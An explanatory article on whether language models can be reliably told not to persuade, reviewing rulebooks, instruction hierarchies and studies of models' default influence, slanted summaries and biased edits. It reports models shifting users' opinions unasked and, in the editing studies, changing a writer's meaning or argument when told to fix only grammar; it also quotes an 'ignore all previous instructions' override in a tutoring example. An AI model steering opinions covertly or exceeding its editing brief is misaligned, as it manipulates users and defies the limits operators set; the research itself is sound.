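# Can Language Models Be Reliably Instructed Not to Persuade Users?

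## What does it mean to tell a language model not to persuade?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these programs on enormous amounts of writing and then train them again to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask them questions that have no agreed answer, such as how to vote on a ballot measure or whether to leave a job. Some of those who deploy the models would prefer that they only explain the dispute. A city that runs a chatbot about local policy, for example, has reason not to want it to argue for one side. Someone making a hard decision may also want the facts without advice.

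A directive not to persuade is an instruction not to argue for a conclusion or steer the user towards one. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of the company's public rulebook for model behaviour, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. Its example was a user who believes that the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the model gives the scientific consensus once. When the user insists, it answers that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular, because a model that never presses a point may leave users misinformed.

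By October 2025, OpenAI had changed its rulebook. OpenAI (2025) forbade a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, but now marked "I'm not here to convince you!" as the wrong answer to a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), under the October 2026 edition the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. An operator who wants a chatbot that never argues for a position, even when a user asks it to, has to add an instruction.

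### How the instruction reaches the model

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text in front of it. Software picks one of them, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The text in front of the model at any moment is its context. If c is the context at the start and t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

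P(reply | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A directive not to persuade is part of the text in c. When it works, it makes some replies less probable and others more probable. A reply that ends "so the city should go ahead" may become very rare once the directive is in the context, but the formula does not rule it out. Sending the same prompt twice can also produce one reply that complies and one that does not.

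Two parties usually supply the instructions. The operator, the company or person who deploys the model, places text called the system prompt before the conversation. The user types the messages that follow. All of this goes into the model's context as one string of tokens, with markers that show which party each message came from. (In OpenAI's scheme, the operator is a "developer", and "system" messages come from OpenAI itself.) Users typically do not see the operator's text, as OpenAI notes, so a person asking about a ballot measure may not know that the operator has told the model not to take a side.

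Instructions from the two parties can conflict, so developers train models to rank them. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then system messages, then the developer's messages, then the user's, and last a layer of guidelines that context alone can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2026 edition with its predecessor and found this order fundamentally unchanged. In an example from the 2024 draft, a developer has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints and never the full solution, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wanted the model to keep giving hints. By the same logic, a user who writes "just tell me which side is right" does not cancel an operator's instruction not to persuade.

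Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by comparing Claude to an employee. Claude should treat an operator roughly as a new employee treats a manager, and follow restrictive or odd instructions as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Anthropic's example is an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing current weather, presumably so that customers don't take the chatbot's remarks as a forecast of delays. An instruction not to persuade users easily meets that standard.

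The same instruction carries less authority when it comes from the user. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a developer have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and if a user of that product asked for no arguments, the request would conflict with the developer's higher-ranking instruction. But Anthropic says that, whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests.

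Models learn this ranking in post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Like any trained tendency, it can fail. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rulebook, and Constantin reports the same admission a year later.

### Attempts, effects and manipulation

The verb "persuade" can refer to an attempt or a result. "She persuaded him" means that she succeeded, but "she spent an hour persuading him" can be true even if she failed. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) separates the two senses. It defines a persuasion attempt as text that advocates a position, gives one-sided arguments or uses rhetorical techniques to influence beliefs, whether or not anybody's belief changes. It defines success as a measurable change in the user's belief after the conversation.

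That change is the persuasive effect, and researchers estimate it by comparing people who talked to a model with a control group. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people in the UK argued about politics with 19 different models. Afterward, their attitudes differed from the control group's by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

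Social science definitions of persuasion usually add intent. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) follows a standard textbook in describing persuasion as intentional, free of coercion and typically done through language. Nobody can observe a model's intent directly in its reply, so Chang and colleagues instead classify the text and treat persuasion attempts as a sign of the model's propensity to persuade. An operator checking for compliance also has mostly the text to go on.

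Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. Anthropic defines it as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It permits evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments, and even appeals to emotion or self-interest if they are accurate and relevant. Simon makes a similar distinction, in which persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them. So a model can avoid manipulation and still breach a directive not to persuade, for example by writing an honest, well-sourced essay in favour of one side.

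Informing is harder to distinguish from persuading, since both may consist entirely of true sentences. A writer who wants to inform includes what the reader needs to judge the question, even when it counts against the writer's own opinion, while one who wants to persuade selects what leads to the conclusion. OpenAI accordingly lists selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints alongside psychological manipulation as ways of steering a user.

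Even with this distinction, information can change minds. In the study Simon describes, the models that included more facts in their answers changed people's views more. This suggests that facts account for much of the persuasive effect, but those models were arguing a side, so the result does not show that an even-handed set of facts would change views as much.

### Four readings of the directive

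An operator who writes "do not argue for any conclusion" could therefore mean at least four things, listed below from weakest to strongest. Each includes the requirements of those before it.

1. No verdict: the reply does not say which answer is right.
2. No one-sided argument: the reply does not make the case for one answer and neglect the others.
3. No rhetorical technique: the reply does not use wording, order, emotional appeal or similar devices to favour an answer.
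4. No change of view: the user leaves the conversation with the opinion they brought to it.

The demands about verdicts, one-sidedness and technique roughly match the three parts of Chang and colleagues' definition of an attempt to persuade. The demand for no change of view concerns the effect on the user.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should adopt rent control, a legal limit on how much landlords may charge or how fast they may raise the rent. The operator's system prompt tells the model not to argue for any conclusion. The model could reply like this:

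> That is a decision for you and your fellow residents. Rent control gives tenants predictable housing costs, lets families stay near their schools and jobs, and protects older people on fixed incomes from sudden increases.

There is no verdict here, and a program that searched the text for "the city should" would pass it. But every sentence after the opening disclaimer points the same way, and a reader with no prior opinion can finish the argument unaided. The reply satisfies the no-verdict reading and fails the ban on one-sided argument. Bringing in the other side repairs that:

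> Supporters say rent control lets a grandmother stay in the home where she raised her children. Opponents say it reduces the expected return on investment in rental property.

Each side now gets one sentence and one argument, but the supporters have a grandmother and the opponents have a rate of return. The tilt is easy to reverse. Give the opponents a young couple who search for months for a flat that nobody built, give the supporters "lower variance in household expenditure", and the reply leans the other way with the same number of arguments on each side. This is framing: the choice of which true facts to give, in what order and in what words. The reply is two-sided and still fails the ban on rhetorical technique. A plainer version might run:

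> Rent control limits how fast landlords can raise rents. Supporters argue that it protects current tenants and lets them stay in their neighbourhoods. Opponents argue that it discourages building and leaves fewer homes for newcomers. The effects depend partly on details such as whether the limit covers new buildings.

A determined critic could object that the opponents speak last, but any reply that gives both sides must put one of them last. How much the ban on technique rules out depends on what counts as a technique. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, labelled simulated everyday conversations using a taxonomy of 40 techniques that includes logical appeal and encouragement as well as framing. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model turns. By that standard the plain reply probably fails too, since it reports reasons, and banning everything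 on the list would rule out most explanation. This reading of the directive is usable only if "technique" means a device that favours one answer over another.

Even then, it is hard to say exactly where persuasion begins. OpenAI published a sample of a balanced reply to a question about whether governments should raise taxes on the wealthy. The reply covers both sides, but it states as fact that such taxes can raise significant revenue, while it introduces the claim that they discourage investment with "Opponents suggest". Reasonable people could disagree about whether that difference in wording favors raising taxes.

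A tenant who has only ever heard the supporters' case for rent control reads the plain reply, considers for the first time that a limit might discourage building, and comes away less sure. Her view has changed, so the reply fails the strongest reading. The identical text passes with a housing economist who has known both arguments for twenty years, because the economist's view stays the same. Whether a reply changes a view depends on both the reply and the reader, but a rule about outputs governs only the reply. To guarantee no change, the rule would have to exclude anything relevant that some user might not already know, and the operator cannot know what each user knows.

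Refusing to discuss a topic does not solve the problem either. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a form of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Even if that overstates the case, a reply such as "I can't discuss rent control" may lead a user to suspect that the idea is disreputable.

The no-change reading also has to include the other demands, because on its own it would allow a crude harangue that left the reader unmoved. Few operators can want it, because people ask questions to learn something, and what they learn sometimes changes their minds. It makes more sense to hold the model to the readings that concern its text and to measure persuasive effect separately.

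### What "reliably" asks for

A model follows the directive reliably if it rarely fails across topics, phrasings, users and long conversations, so one plain reply is weak evidence of reliability. "Should my city adopt rent control?" is an easy test. "Why do economists hate rent control?" is harder because it builds a conclusion into the question. A user who asks five times for a straight answer also puts pressure on the model that a single prompt does not.

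Small failure rates also add up over a long conversation. If a model breaches the directive in 1% of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 50 replies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real failures probably cluster on particular subjects or with particular users instead of occurring independently. A model could then comply in 99% of all conversations and still fail in most of those about abortion, so an operator running an information service on abortion law could not rely on the overall figure. Anyone who claims that a model reliably refrains from persuading therefore has to specify which reading they mean and over what range of conversations. The acceptable failure rate depends on the use, and an election office will want a much lower one than a recipe site.

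## Do models persuade when nobody has asked them to?

An instruction not to persuade is useful only if the model would otherwise persuade. If ordinary replies didn't change people's opinions, an operator could drop the instruction, and a test that found no persuasion under it would be little evidence that it works. Researchers therefore need to measure how often models make persuasion attempts in everyday conversation. They also need to measure default influence, which is the persuasive effect of a model that has no instruction to persuade and no stance to defend.

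### Techniques in everyday replies

Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model turns. To create the conversations, they took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of how things work, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many more people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or correcting, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 answered.

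The researchers ran 6,000 conversations, one for each combination of 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions. In half of them, they told the model to convince the user that its answer was correct. In the other half, they asked only for the next response an AI would make, and the near-universal figure comes from that half. Logical appeal, the use of reasoning to support a point, appeared in 68.9% of turns in that half, and framing in 34.3%. The researchers also labelled 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Of these, 63.4% contained a persuasion technique and 22.6% a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did, and only people made threats.

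The high headline figure is very weak evidence about whether models steer users towards a conclusion, because the taxonomy counts giving reasons as persuasion. The researchers' example of a logical appeal for the labelling model was a passage explaining that nicotine patches deliver a lower dose of nicotine without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, and so wean the body off gradually. This is also just how patches work, and a package leaflet explaining it would count as persuasion by the same standard. Encouragement, another listed technique, appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, and few operators would want to forbid it there. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that a message containing one of these techniques is not necessarily persuasive.

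The labels are also noisy. Two expert annotators labelled 53 model replies and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.847 with all the labels pooled but 0.597 when every technique counted equally, however rare. They evidently agreed well on the common techniques and much less on some of the others.

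An LLM judge (a language model used to classify another model's output) then labelled the full set, naming up to three techniques per turn. Only 58.3% of its labels matched one that either annotator had given. On a looser measure, which normally counts a reply as correct if any one of the labels is right, it scored 98.1%. A better judge would probably still find a technique from the taxonomy in almost every turn, so the headline result should hold, but the percentages for particular techniques are less reliable. On the human replies, the judge scored only 73.3% on the looser measure, and this difference in accuracy may explain part of the gap between people and models.

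When the researchers told the models to convince the user, logical appeal rose by only 8.4 percentage points compared with the other half of the audit, because the models were already giving reasons most of the time. Framing rose by 18.4 points, to about half of all turns. Reflective thinking, the taxonomy's term for questions that invite users to think the matter through for themselves, fell from about 21% of turns to 3.7%. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment in which people chose products with a chatbot's help, also reports that an instruction to persuade "changed the picture dramatically", with no significant differences between five frontier models. So models without such an instruction do not argue as hard as they can, but counting techniques does not show whether they still persuade people.

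### Measured changes of opinion

Two experiments from 2026 address this directly. Both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK how far feminism had gone, on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Participants answered at the start and again at the end. In between, 452 of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The other 164, the control group, recorded a short statement of their own views and had no contact with a model.

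In a two-sentence system prompt for the condition with no assigned stance, the researchers told GPT-4o that its conversation partner was "interested in discussing whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough" and asked it to keep responses under 125 tokens and "try to keep the conversation going". In two other conditions, they added a sentence giving GPT-4o a position, either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, and another asking it to maintain that stance "if tenable". They never told it to persuade anyone or to be neutral, so the condition with no assigned stance measures its default influence, not whether it follows an instruction to be neutral.

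People who talked to GPT-4o when it had no assigned stance moved an average of 0.54 points towards "not far enough", while the control group moved 0.22 points in the same direction. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Frantzi and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.37 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.14. Opinion shifted 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o was assigned that stance, and 0.38 points the other way when it was assigned the "too far" stance.

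Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested factual text instead of conversation. Their 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia's account. Others read an account by GPT-4o, which was either the default version or one with a liberal or conservative framing. The researchers produced the framed versions by seeding the model with political opinions from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate.

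Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia, 3.57 for the default summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones.

The two studies used different scales. Dividing each shift by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much answers vary within a group, makes the shifts comparable.

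| What GPT-4o produced | Shift towards the feminist or liberal side | Shift in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, no assigned stance | 0.37 points | 0.14 |
| Conversation, "not far enough" | 0.96 points | 0.36 |
| Conversation, "too far" | −0.38 points | −0.14 |
| Summary, default | 0.10 points | 0.14 |
| Summary, liberal framing | 0.21 points | 0.28 |
| Summary, conservative framing | −0.11 points | −0.13 |

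The conversation figures compare people with the control group and use the initial spread of opinions, which was 2.68 points. The summary figures compare people with those who read Wikipedia.

Both default effects are 0.14 SD. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group past roughly six in every hundred of its members. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 0.37 points would be 3.7, compared with about 10 in the large UK study in which 19 models argued a political side. The topics and methods differ too much for an exact ratio, but GPT-4o's default influence looks like a modest fraction of what models achieve when they argue on purpose.

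The default condition, with no assigned stance, also leaned to one side in both experiments. Compared with that condition, the "not far enough" stance moved opinion a further 0.59 points, and the "too far" stance moved it 0.75 points the other way. These effects are about equal, given the errors in the estimates. They look unequal when compared with the control group because GPT-4o already leaned toward "not far enough" by default.

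Frantzi and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation, that GPT-4o argued better for the side it already favoured. According to their LLM judge, the model introduced new facts or examples in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations, 88% of the "too far" ones and 73% of those with no assigned stance. When GPT-4o had to defend "too far", it dodged the point by changing the subject in 55% of conversations. It engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it defended "not far enough". The researchers acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far". The judge was least reliable when coding the use of evidence, so the exact percentages for new facts or examples deserve some caution.

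Flattery does not seem to explain the result. The judge classed 98.2% of the conversations with no assigned stance as sycophantic, meaning that GPT-4o praised the user or softened its disagreement so much that the user's position went more or less unchallenged. Yet sycophancy had no detectable association with opinion change. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random and few conversations lacked it. But if GPT-4o had only echoed its users, we would not expect it to move them all in one direction.

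### How secure is the default effect?

Neither experiment perfectly isolates a lean. The control group in the feminism study never had a conversation, but its members still shifted by 0.22 points after talking to a recorder for about a minute. Ten minutes of discussion with an even-handed partner might have moved them further. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a partner known to be neutral, and it isn't clear where they could have found one. The study also lost 29% of the people who passed its first attention check. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this mostly to technical problems and found no significant difference in dropout between conditions.

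The history study has the better comparison in this respect, because every participant read something. But Wikipedia, its baseline, can't be assumed to be neutral. The 0.10 difference is between two accounts, and it would look the same if GPT-4o's summaries were perfectly balanced and Wikipedia's leaned conservative. The researchers also told GPT-4o to write as a "historian and teacher", which might also have affected the result, but the liberal framing persisted when they tried a simpler instruction without that role.

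More troubling, Shu and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of the default summaries and Wikipedia's when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, which could explain this, but a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence in favour of no effect, gave moderate support to no effect in each group. The liberal framing, by contrast, shifted opinions in all three groups. A strict reader could accept that deliberate framing changes opinions and regard the default effect on history readers as unproven.

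Together, the two studies are stronger evidence of default influence than either is alone. They used different formats, countries and comparison groups, yet found shifts of the same size in the same direction. GPT-4o therefore probably does lean one way on these subjects. The studies don't show that it has a lean on rent control, or that other models lean the same way.

### When a summary changes the emphasis

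A study of product reviews suggests how much a summary can influence readers when it badly distorts its source. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) selected neutral or negative reviews that a language model had summarised as positive. Participants read either the original review or the summary and decided whether to buy the product. According to UC San Diego's account of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, there were 70 participants, and the products included headsets, headlamps and radios. People chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading the summary and in 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

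The gap of 32 percentage points makes customers about 62% more likely to buy, although the university describes it as 32% more likely. Both numbers apply only to summaries that the researchers chose because they had turned a lukewarm or bad review into a good one. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier draft by the same team, reports that only about 4% of review summaries across four models turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth.

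A shopper who reads these summaries at random will therefore see muted praise more often than invented praise. If the 4% of summaries that invent praise each raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points and nothing else mattered, the average rise would be a little over one point, and the muted praise would reduce it. The experiment shows that a summary can change a decision without giving any advice, but not that chatbots generally make people buy more.

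One of the paper's reviewers objected that it had no human summaries for comparison. Anyone who condenses a text has to decide what to keep, and a person might change the tone just as often. Alessa and colleagues accepted that their study could not show whether models do worse than people. They replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option, so the practical question is whether the models' distortions are acceptable. That seems right for a directive not to persuade, because an operator who asked for neutrality still gets a slanted text, even if a person would have slanted it too.

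### Why a small lean matters to an operator

All this evidence comes from older models and covers only a few topics. GPT-4o has since been withdrawn, and the review study relied on GPT-3.5 and mostly small open models. Feminism and two left-wing protest movements are a narrow sample of political topics. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to events such as anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, but for those events they examined only the text and did not test readers. Current models may lean less or in a different direction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) extends the measurement to policy proposals, using a system prompt that only tells the model to conceal its name and maker.

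Neither opinion study followed people over time. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible if the answers consistently lean the same way. The effect could equally fade within days, or stop growing once a reader has absorbed the slant. Studies that test a single reading cannot show which of these happens.

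Even a small slant changes what an operator has to ask for. Suppose a museum uses a chatbot to describe the Seattle strike and adds "do not argue for any conclusion" to the system prompt. An accurate summary may contain no verdict and no appeal to the reader, so the model can comply without changing the text. If the slant lies in which facts come first and which words describe the strikers, the model has to recognise and correct it in its own summary, which is probably harder than withholding an opinion. An instruction could remove more from spoken conversations like those about feminism, because GPT-4o often volunteered new facts and examples in them. Nobody knows how much of the 0.37 points would have remained, since Frantzi and colleagues did not test the model with an instruction to stay neutral.

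A lean also makes it easy to misjudge whether an instruction has worked. The model without an assigned stance shifted views by 0.37 points, compared with 0.96 for the "not far enough" stance, so an operator who compared only those two conditions might call it neutral. The 0.37-point shift shows up only in a comparison with people who never talked to the model. Users are unlikely to report it either. In the feminism study, they rated the conversations about equally persuasive in all three conditions, although the measured effects differed in size and direction.

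Alessa and colleagues tried telling models not to slant their summaries. In one prompt, they described the model as an unbiased summariser, told it not to alter the sentiment of the text and added "Do not incorporate framing bias." With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the share of news interview summaries whose sentiment differed from the original fell from 21.9% to 21.0%. For product reviews, it rose from 14.5% to 15.2%.

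## What happens when models are told to stay neutral?

Models larger than the small one Alessa and colleagues tested respond better to a prompt to stay neutral, at least when asked a political question directly. They do less well when editing other people's writing, where word choice alone can introduce a slant. Very few experiments have tested whether an instruction to be neutral affects users' opinions.

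### Answers to political questions

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, ran one of the largest tests. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to compare the anonymised answers and judge their slant. They collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Democrats saw the slant too, though Republicans saw more of it.

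The researchers then prompted models to take a neutral stance. Readers saw less slant in the new answers, particularly if they were Republicans, and trusted them more. Harrison quotes two answers on whether the United States should keep the death penalty. One, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolition because it "promotes fairness" and left out victims' families and deterrence. The other, from a Google model given the neutral prompt, presented strong arguments for both sides and ended by noting that the states remain divided. Comparing these answers overstates the prompt's effect, because readers already rated Google's models as the least slanted.

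An answer like Google's withholds a verdict and makes the case for both sides, so it satisfies the two weakest readings of a directive not to persuade. It is harder to tell from readers' ratings whether it also avoids favouring a side through technique. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex" and phrases such as "careful consideration". Readers may have responded partly to these signals of fairness, which a model could produce without changing which facts it selects. Hall accepts that answers users think are neutral may not be factually correct, and adds that a neutral answer can reinforce the status quo.

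Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a newer model with a more specific instruction. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 divisive American issues, some worded calmly and some with obvious anger. GPT-5.4 gave four answers to each question. One was its default answer, two took the perspective of one side each, and the fourth was a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The researchers then asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions and how much they approved of the answers, and converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1.

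| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced format cut the approval gap between conservatives and liberals from 0.12 to 0.01, mostly because conservatives' approval rose by 0.08, while liberals' fell by only 0.03. The format worked less well on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because there "are not two sides of this coin".

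This is one of the clearest successes in the literature. The format almost rules out a one-sided answer, and GPT-5.4 followed it. But whether readers approve of an answer is a poor guide to how much it persuades them. One participant liked a default answer about the minimum wage from Google's Gemini because "I didn't think of it that way before," and may well have changed their mind because of it.

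### Edits to other people's writing

Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a post has already chosen the conclusion. Researchers can compare the edited post with the original, a baseline they lack for answers to open questions. If edits consistently shift posts in one direction, the model has a lean, and researchers can detect it without defining a perfectly neutral post. Because editing doesn't call for the model's own opinion, it mostly tests the ban on rhetorical technique.

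Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. The models either improved a social media post or turned an argument into one. Eight of the models have weights that anyone can download, and the ninth is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The system prompt always included an instruction to preserve the original's voice and meaning.

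To measure bias, the researchers needed a number for the opinion in each text. They first converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A classifier compared its position with the average position of human texts in favour of the topic and the average position of those against. It then gave a score between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The researchers used five classifiers per topic and gave the more accurate ones more weight. If x is the score of the original post and y the score of the edited version, then

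bias = y − x

Suppose a supporter's post goes from 0.70 to 0.80 and an opponent's from 0.20 to 0.30. Both edits have a bias of +0.10, although the supporter now sounds more convinced and the opponent less. An editor that only made every post more forceful would raise supporters' scores and lower opponents' scores. The sample contained equal or nearly equal numbers of each, so those shifts would largely cancel, and a clear average bias therefore means that the model's edits favour one side.

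Google's Gemma 3 12B had such a bias on every topic in the main analysis, moving posts towards "in favour" on all of them except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a left-wing or right-wing slant cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the effect may be a general tendency to make posts sound more approving, which would still be a bias against users who wanted to criticise either politician.

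Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to state its own view on each topic and scored the statements in the same way. The correlation between stated view and editing bias was 0.41, which means that stated views account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias between models and topics. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits made posts less favourable. An operator who checks a writing tool by asking the underlying model for its opinions will therefore miss much of this bias.

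The study compares edits with the originals, so it does not show what the models would have done without the instruction to preserve meaning, though they might have done worse. Other instructions did change the lean. When the system prompt began with an ideological viewpoint, the bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. A prompt that specifies a direction can therefore shift a model's usual lean, whereas an instruction to preserve the meaning relies on the model to detect its own drift.

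Small shifts in individual posts might also add up. In a simulation based on part of Twitter's network, 60% of users let Gemma edit their posts, and average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits. The shift grows because simulated users adjust their opinions to the edited posts they read, and Gemma then edits what they write next. This result depends on a simplified model of how people influence one another, and nobody has observed the effect in a real network.

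### When the prompt supplies the lean

An operator's own wording can make a model less neutral. X (formerly Twitter) has an "Explain this post" feature that asks xAI's model Grok for background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's prompt, which X publishes, five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and collected 1,170 claims from Grok. An LLM judge labelled each claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

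For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

The prompt contains four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. One begins "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions. This guideline accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining difference could have been due to chance, but 78 posts are too few to rule out a slight lean.

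Another of Grok's guidelines, to include only context and backstory, made neutral claims more common. This is modest evidence in favour of the directive not to persuade, since the two instructions are much the same. But X had put the guideline in the same prompt as a sentence that shifted the output towards one side, and the words quoted above do not mention abortion. An operator who adds a line about neutrality to a long system prompt therefore has to test the whole prompt.

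### Corrections that change the argument

An instruction to correct only the grammar should leave a model even less room to persuade. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to fixing surface errors without changing the content.

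One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the student's reason. In its version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. This also makes the sentence worse, because drawbacks that don't outweigh the benefits are a strange reason for not being ready.

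The students' own revisions changed the meaning of their essays a little, in many different directions. The models' edits changed it more, and in the same general direction, even when the models were told to make only grammatical or minimal changes. When told to make minimal changes, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, whereas students typically changed their use of any word class by less than 5%.

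The expert's comments sometimes concerned claims and evidence, so a model given those comments and told to change only the grammar had conflicting instructions. This probably does not explain everything, because the emotional tone of the edits changed even more when the researchers left the comments out. The evidence that the edits favoured self-driving cars is weaker. Abdulhai and colleagues base that claim on reading examples such as Claude Haiku's, while their measurements show only that the models changed the text more than they should have, and in similar ways.

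In a separate experiment in the same paper, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and some had access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let it write a large part of the text were 68.9% more likely than people without a model to produce an essay that took no side. They chose how much to rely on it, so people with weak opinions may have relied on it more. If the model did cause the difference, its default behaviour would have suited an operator who wanted neutrality, but not a writer who wanted to argue a position.

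### Can a model recognise slant?

A model has to find the bias in a text before it can remove it. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors to avoid stating opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium to label edits from Wikipedia's history as biased or neutral. The edits came in pairs, one that an editor had flagged as biased and that editor's corrected version.

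At best, the models judged 64% of edits correctly as biased or neutral, when guessing would have given 50%. Neither including the policy's text in the prompt nor adding ten examples of editors' decisions made a significant difference. The models also evidently applied the same written standard differently. GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the edits as biased when given no examples, while Mistral Medium tended to miss bias.

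GPT-4 did better at rewriting, removing 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed from the biased passages. But it also made many changes unrelated to neutrality, despite an instruction to keep changes to a minimum, and it added more than it removed. The models in the editing studies by Tsirtsis and Abdulhai also went beyond the edits they were asked to make.

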